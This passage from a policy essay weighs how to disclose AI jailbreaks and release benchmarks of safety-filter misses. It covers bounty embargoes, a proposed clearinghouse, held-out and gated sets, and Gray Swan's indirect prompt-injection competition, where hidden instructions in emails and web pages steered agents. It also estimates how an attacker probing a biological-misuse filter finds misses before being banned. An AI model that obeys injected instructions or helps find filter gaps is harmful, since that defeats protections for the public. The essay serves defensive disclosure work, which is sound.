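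A jailbreak that one developer has fixed may still work on other companies' models. The developer could use this to defend a longer embargo, but it is also a reason to let the finder warn those companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the bounty agreements don't clearly allow such warnings, so a longer embargo could keep the jailbreak from both the public and the other developers who need to act.

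Some of their other objections concern incentives. Companies grade the severity of reports against rubrics that researchers often can't see, and a company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to underrate them. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from accepting reports, since a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show that this fear caused any particular company's silence, and understaffing could explain an unanswered email just as well.

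Strict terms can also drive researchers away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. On the forum Hacker News, most reactions to OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 were critical, and one user with relevant interests said that signing an NDA was a lot to ask. Forum complaints are weak evidence of how many skilled testers stay away, but any who do can still publish without warning. Anthropic has also written that a lack of well-paid legitimate channels could tempt a malicious researcher to sell a jailbreak rather than report it.

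Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements that would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. A researcher who submits a filter's misses on a benchmark to one of the current bounty programmes may lose the right to publish those results, even after the company has fixed every one. Narrower terms would at least let the researcher describe publicly what kinds of request the filter missed and how long the repair took.

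Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, so both have an interest in the outcome. Their quotations from the bounty terms are strong evidence regardless, but their account of how companies treat reports comes largely from their own experience.

### Proposals for a clearinghouse

*Policy Pulse* argues that a universal jailbreak is a coordination problem, not a bug in one company's product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do for AI what CERT/CC does for software. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, and grade the reports against a common standard. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a fix. Afterwards, it would help researchers publish, pay them from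 a fund supported by the companies, and release statistics on how long each company took.

In June 2026, CNAS proposed a government process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). The agencies would take in each new jailbreak, reproduce it and its variants, test them on models across the industry and assess how serious they are. They would also meet model providers every month to judge whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

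The two proposals differ most over who decides when the public finds out. Under the clearinghouse plan, researchers could publish with the clearinghouse's support once the embargo ended. Under the CNAS plan, the government process would authorise disclosure in a way that minimised the security risk. Officials could prevent a dangerous release, but they could also delay an embarrassing one. The NSA also spies on foreign computer systems, so it has its own uses for unpublished flaws. An independent body's weakness is that it would depend on the companies it grades for money and cooperation.

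Either body would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, some of them not yet fixed, which would make its records more valuable to a thief than any single company's. If a benchmark found misses in five companies' filters, the clearinghouse could also send each company its own misses, check which ones transfer, and wait until all five had made repairs, which no individual developer could do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that it could also securely host shared datasets for training filters, so companies could learn from one another's misses before those became public.

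## Ways to release a boundary benchmark and how to choose among them

The owner of a boundary benchmark can release its parts separately, to different people and at different times. In the 1,000-item example, where a filter blocks 920 harmful requests and misses 80, the parts are the label definitions, the items, the 8% miss rate and the list of the 80 misses. Organisations that test AI systems have tried several combinations, and researchers who study DNA-screening software and deepfake detectors have faced the same choice.

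### Full release

With full release, anyone, whether defender or attacker, can download the items, the labels and the item-level results. The owner has little to do beyond building the benchmark. The developer of any filter named in the results has to repair it quickly, and the public bears the harm from misuse until then.

A public benchmark helps defenders only if they use it. By March 2024, evaluations of the leading models had used only 12 of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, according to a count cited by Kaiyom and colleagues. Smaller developers may have used others, but a benchmark's owner can't assume that the developers who need a list of misses will read it just because it is public. Sending them the list before publishing it takes almost no effort and gives them a head start.

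Full release also shortens a benchmark's useful life, because public items leak into training data. The owner has to keep writing new items or accept that the scores will mean less each year.

### Written categories with a few examples

An owner could instead describe the kinds of request that a filter gets wrong and add a few examples, preferably harmless ones. Attackers don't get the benchmark's ready-made requests, and developers still learn where to look. But developers have to write their own test items, which is easier for a large company than a small one.

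The UK AI Security Institute made a similar choice about its automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters. It published success rates, costs and advice on monitoring, but withheld the code, the attack strings and some details of the method to make the attack less likely to spread. It also told both companies before publishing. An expert took several weeks to reproduce the attack with the Institute's help, so attackers without that help would probably need longer. The missing details also make it harder for outside researchers to test another company's filter in the same way.

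Nobody can check or act on a vague description of a weakness, but a precise one may reveal the pattern behind many misses. An owner should therefore give a precise description of an unrepaired weakness only to people who can repair it.

### Public practice items and a held-out set

Some owners publish practice items but keep a held-out set, which they run themselves. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe the largest example, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, whose board includes both companies and academics. It has 24,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime and privacy. Half are for practice and half for official tests, and MLCommons drew both halves at random from the same pool. MLCommons' *Technical Users* page lists the conditions for each kind of test:

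| Test | Prompts | Who can see the prompts | What judges the answers | Can developers publish the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 of the practice prompts | Anyone | Open-source software | No |
| Practice | 12,000 | People who request them and accept a licence | Open-source software or MLCommons' private evaluator | No |
| Official | 12,000 | MLCommons keeps them confidential | MLCommons' private evaluator | Yes |

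Developers can use the practice prompts to find and fix errors, and customers can compare official grades. Most of the extra work falls to MLCommons, which needs twice as many prompts and has to run the official tests. It also keeps reserve prompts to swap in if developers seem to be learning the test.

A large gap between a model's practice and official results would be one sign of this. If a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts, chance alone would rarely make the two results differ by more than 0.4 percentage points. That margin would be wider if many prompts were variations on a few templates.

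Rankings can change greatly when entries are tested on private data. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) gives an example from Facebook's contest for software that detects AI-generated video. The entry that ranked first on videos Facebook had made for the contest was about 83% accurate on them. On videos from real users, it was about 57% accurate and ranked 905th. The two sets contained different kinds of video, so overfitting (learning the peculiarities of the available data) may explain only part of the drop.

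A held-out set can leak during testing. To test a hosted model, MLCommons has to send its prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways the benchmark could fail. MLCommons forbids developers to tune a system to the test and can permanently ban systems that break its rules, but only if it detects the violation. It also keeps the design of its evaluator secret, because a developer could otherwise use the same evaluator as a filter and get a perfect score from an imperfect system.

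These precautions protect the scores better than they protect the public. The practice and official prompts come from the same pool, so an attacker can learn as much about a model's weaknesses from the practice set as from the official one. The owner could keep the most dangerous prompts out of the practice set, but practice results would then no longer predict official ones.

### Gated access

Gated access means releasing items only to people whose identity or purpose the owner has checked. Biosecurity researchers have built an elaborate system of this kind. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins often got past the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

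Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers restricted access to their data and methods. Applicants tell the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The material is divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the software itself.

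Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently, which few academic benchmark owners could afford. Under the plan, IBBIS can lift restrictions when the risks subside, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closes.

A gate on a boundary benchmark would let approved defenders read every item, train on it and dispute its label. Attackers would have to deceive the committee, steal the items or wait for a leak. Leaks become more likely as more people get access. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the items each year. The chance of a leak in a year is then about 5% with five recipients and about 40% with 50. The wide access that small developers need therefore makes the gate less reliable.

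Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya faced the same problem with deepfake detectors. Journalists need them, but they become easier to beat as more people use them. After consulting ten people from media, technology and human rights organisations, they suggested reserving the strongest detectors for a small, trusted group. Charities and other civil-society hubs would vet journalists and give them monitored, limited access to weaker versions. Funders would encourage the hubs to share access widely, but a hub that vetted people carelessly could lose its own access.

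Even well-run gated access excludes some people. Leibowicz and colleagues warn that users in poorer countries could get little access to detectors if nobody funds suitable organisations there. A university or start-up in such a country might have the same trouble getting a gated benchmark. Their proposal only partly fits benchmarks, because a journalist using a detector needs only its verdict, while a developer using a benchmark often needs to read the items. When a developer needs only a score, the benchmark's owner can run the test for them.

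If access to a benchmark is restricted, an independent committee would be more credible in controlling it than the company whose filter is being tested, because the company could turn away its critics.

### Delayed release

The DNA-screening researchers also delayed publication, working confidentially for 10 months with synthesis companies and others on better screening. They published only after companies had widely adopted the patches. The patched software caught nearly all the dangerous sequences in their tests, but they still restricted access to the data. When a few misses could do great harm, it may therefore be necessary to restrict access as well as delay publication.

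Delaying a boundary benchmark's release while giving the filter's developer early notice takes nothing from that developer, but other defenders have to wait. Attackers lose access to the filter's misses during the period when they are most useful. The delay achieves little if the developer never acts, which is why software embargoes have deadlines. It also achieves little if the repaired filter still allows rewordings of the same requests, and the benchmark's owner has to pay for retesting before release to check this.

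Gray Swan combined several kinds of release after a competition that it ran with AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe the results. Participants hid instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code to see if AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) would obey them. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers chose 2,679 successful attacks for a benchmark and divided the material as follows:

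- The public got the testing software without the attacks, plus 95 attacks on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. None of the 95 had worked on the closed models, which only their developers can run.
- Each developer that took part got the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models.
- The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, got all the data.
- Other researchers can ask the organisers to run the full benchmark for them.

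The public attacks make up about 3.5% of the benchmark. The release protected closed models well because it gave their developers the data they needed to fix them, without giving attackers anything that had worked on those models.

Businesses that use Qwen bore more of the risk because the published attacks work on their model and no company can update all the copies at once. The paper's authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but nobody from Alibaba, which develops Qwen. However, attackers could already test Qwen privately, so the 95 attacks probably saved them less work than attacks on a closed model would have.

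The results of a transfer test also go out of date, because an attack that failed on every closed model in the competition might succeed on a later one. Dziemian and colleagues also analyse strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 test scenarios and on several model families. Those strategies may remain useful to attackers longer than the 95 attacks.

Running new rounds makes delayed release easier, because the owner no longer needs the old items to rank new models. The first competition offered $40,000 in prizes, and its organisers planned to repeat it every quarter with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds from late 2025 to August 2026. An academic group would struggle to pay for repeated rounds, so it would have to use the same items for longer.

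### Overall scores without item-level results

By early December 2026, Gray Swan had published reports on 78 models, based on its 17 private benchmarks. Gray Swan says it keeps the benchmark items private to avoid contamination, but keeping them private also prevents attackers from getting a list of items that filters miss. A developer can't fix specific failures from a percentage alone, so the benchmark's owner has to share those failures with the developer privately.

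Some benchmark owners also withhold the names of the models they tested. MLCommons tested 39 text models for its draft jailbreak benchmark and published neither the attacks nor the models' names. It withheld the attacks to avoid helping malicious users and to protect the benchmark. Customers learn that safety scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average under attack, but not which models resisted the attacks best. MLCommons planned to name the models in the first full version.

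Readers of a private benchmark also have to trust the person or model that judges the answers. MLCommons reports that the automatic judge in this draft has a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%. On the usual reading, the judge passes 17.1% of harmful answers and flags 29.7% of acceptable ones. A system that gave harmful answers to 10% of prompts would appear to do so about 35% of the time. MLCommons says these error rates are too high for high-stakes decisions, but publishing them at least lets readers roughly correct the results without seeing any prompts.

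Benchmark results can show where a class of filters becomes unreliable without naming the filters. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four patched DNA-screening tools on about 700,000 fragments of dangerous sequences and 170,000 harmless ones. They published graphs of where each tool's detection rate starts to fall, but identified the tools only by number. The records of what each tool flagged are available only through IBBIS.

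The graphs show the tools' decision boundaries without naming the tools. This gives limited protection because there are only four tools, so an attacker needs at most four guesses. It also makes the paper less useful to DNA companies choosing a tool, because the tools differed considerably in accuracy and the companies can't tell which is which.

### Features or hashes in place of items

EMBER2024 provides features and hashes of malicious files instead of the files themselves. A benchmark owner could do the same with prompts, so attackers would get no text to paste into a chatbot. A developer could use the hashes to find and remove exact copies of test items in its training data without reading them. But the hashes wouldn't help the developer train or test a filter. Attackers could also guess short prompts and check them against the hashes, as researchers did with the phrases in Chrome's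 phishing filter.

Numerical features would be more useful for training. The owner could run each prompt through a language model and publish the list of numbers it produces. Developers could then train a simple filter on those numbers, but they would all have to use the same language model, even after better ones became available. Features detailed enough for training might also let someone reconstruct much of the original text, so the owner would have to test for that before release.

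### Openness against restriction

One reason to release a benchmark openly is that independent researchers can then check its labels and scores. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (The Tech, 2025) reports that *Science* rejected the first version of the DNA-screening paper because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and one of the researchers, wasn't surprised, because they were trying to stop malicious people from reproducing it. The journal accepted tiered access, but a scientist whom the committee turns down still can't check the work.

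Open release also helps developers who would not be invited to a restricted one. In Gray Swan's competition, the companies that took part got the attacks on their own models, while a start-up that didn't take part got 95 attacks on someone else's. Restricting access may hurt such a developer most after a leak, when attackers have the benchmark items and the developer may not know they exist.

The case for restricting access is strongest when a mistake would be permanent. An owner can publish a private benchmark later but can't recall a public one. While the evidence about attackers is thin, this favours starting with restricted access and setting a date to reconsider, although some filters will stay unrepaired in the meantime.

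Severe harms strengthen this argument. Publishing a list of misses does more good than harm if

D > n × H.

Here D is the harm that publication helps defenders prevent, n is the expected number of extra successful misuses, and H is the average harm from each. Suppose D is $50,000. If each misuse is an abusive message that costs $10 to deal with, publication is worthwhile unless it leads to more than 5,000 extra messages. If the misuse is a biological attack that costs $1 billion, publication does more harm than good if it raises the chance of an attack by more than 1 in 20,000. Nobody can measure an increase that small, so the decision has to rest on judgement.

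Supporters of openness can reply that D also grows, because repairing a biological-misuse filter might prevent the same billion-dollar attack. This is a good reason to tell the developer, but publishing the list adds to D only if the developer would have ignored a private report or if other defenders can also use it.

### Five questions

An owner can start from full release and ask five questions to decide whether to restrict any part of the benchmark.

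1. Whose boundary does the material show, the author's policy line or a named filter's decision boundary? Harmful items that the author chose because a filter missed them can reveal that filter's boundary even without item-level results.
2. How cheaply could an attacker learn the same thing by testing the filter? The answer should include the risk of losing an account as well as the price of queries.
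3. How severe is the harm from one success, and can anyone reverse it? What matters is the extra harm, so the owner should check whether other tools already give the same help.
4. How soon can the developer repair the filter for everyone who relies on it? The repair should also block rewordings of the published requests.
5. Which defenders would lose access, and what could the owner give them instead?

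The first three answers determine whether to restrict anything. Restriction is worthwhile only if the material would save attackers substantial effort or risk, and if the harm is serious enough to outweigh what defenders would lose. If a complete fix is likely soon, delaying release may be enough. Otherwise, the owner should control access to the most dangerous parts. The last answer determines what the owner should provide to people without access, such as harmless items or a free testing service.

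### Three filters

The same 1,000 harmful items and 80 misses lead to different decisions for different filters. The benchmark in this example also includes harmless counterparts to those items. Entries marked "assumed" are judgements not based on measurements.

| Question | Hosted toxicity filter | Hosted biological-misuse filter | Downloadable filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose boundary? | One company's | One company's | That of every copy of one version |
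| Cost of testing all 1,000 items | At most 50 cents | Little money, but likely bans | Only the computing |
| Harm from one success | An abusive message, usually removable | Possibly many deaths, though the chance is unknown (assumed) | Depends on what the filter protects |
| Time to repair | Weeks (assumed) | Months for a complete repair (assumed) | Weeks for a new version (assumed), but some old copies may never change |
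| Defenders who would lose access | Small platforms and researchers | Other developers and some biosecurity researchers | Businesses that the owner can't identify |
| Suggested release | All items now, and the misses after a short delay | Policy, harmless items and overall score in public, with the rest gated | All items and misses when a better version is out, or at a deadline |

For the toxicity filter, publishing the misses would save each attacker at most 50 cents in queries, or $5,000 across 10,000 attackers. Small platforms could use the items to test their own filters, and delaying publication briefly would let the company fix the worst errors first.

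This choice doesn't depend on whether attackers get banned for testing the filter, because the harm from release is low even if they do. But if some of the misses were severe, such as threats that people could send to real victims, the owner should withhold those items until the company had repaired the filter. The main gap in the evidence is about the benefit of release, since nobody has measured how many small platforms would use the items.

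The biological-misuse filter is harder to judge. Suppose the company bans an account after its third blocked request, and an attacker who has only the harmful items tries them in random order. The filter misses 8% of them, so the chance of finding a miss before the ban is

1 − 0.92³ ≈ 22%.

Publishing the 80 misses would raise that chance to nearly 100% until the company repaired the filter, so withholding the results protects the public considerably if the attacker has only one account. Ten accounts would allow the attacker 30 blocked requests and about a 92% chance of finding a miss without the results. At the weaker 1% ban rate in the earlier example, an attacker with one account would succeed about 90% of the time.

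The owner should therefore restrict access to the harmful items as well as the results, unless the company makes accounts very hard to replace. The company, other developers with similar filters, government institutes and approved researchers could apply for access. Publishing the harmless items would still help developers reduce over-refusal.

The owner could justify a more open release if freely available models already answered the same 80 requests equally well, because attackers would then gain little from the list. If the company showed that its repaired filter also blocked rewordings, the owner could publish old misses after checking that their wording contained no dangerous information. The 22% figure assumes that any miss would be useful to the attacker, which is unlikely if the attacker wants something specific. Public data are also lacking on how quickly companies ban such accounts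 and how often attackers' own requests get through. Boundary items are unusually hard to classify, so a filter probably misses fewer than 8% of ordinary harmful requests.

For the downloadable filter, withholding only the results achieves almost nothing, because attackers can run the benchmark items on a private copy. The owner also can't warn most of the businesses that use the filter without telling everyone. The developer should receive the items the filter missed before they are published, with a deadline so that it can't delay publication indefinitely.

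The owner could hold back 200 of the 1,000 items to test the next version. At a miss rate of 8%, an estimate from those 200 items would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large improvement but not to compare two similar filters.

The release decision can also depend on how dangerous the topic is. If businesses use the filter to block requests for help with biological weapons, attackers can test it freely but still have to write the harmful requests themselves. The benchmark's owner should therefore publish the harmless items and broad categories of error, restrict access to the harmful text, and offer to run the full test for any business that asks. For less dangerous topics, the hardest choice is how long to wait to publish once the developer releases a better version of the filter. That depends on how quickly businesses replace their old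 copies, which nobody has measured for safety filters.
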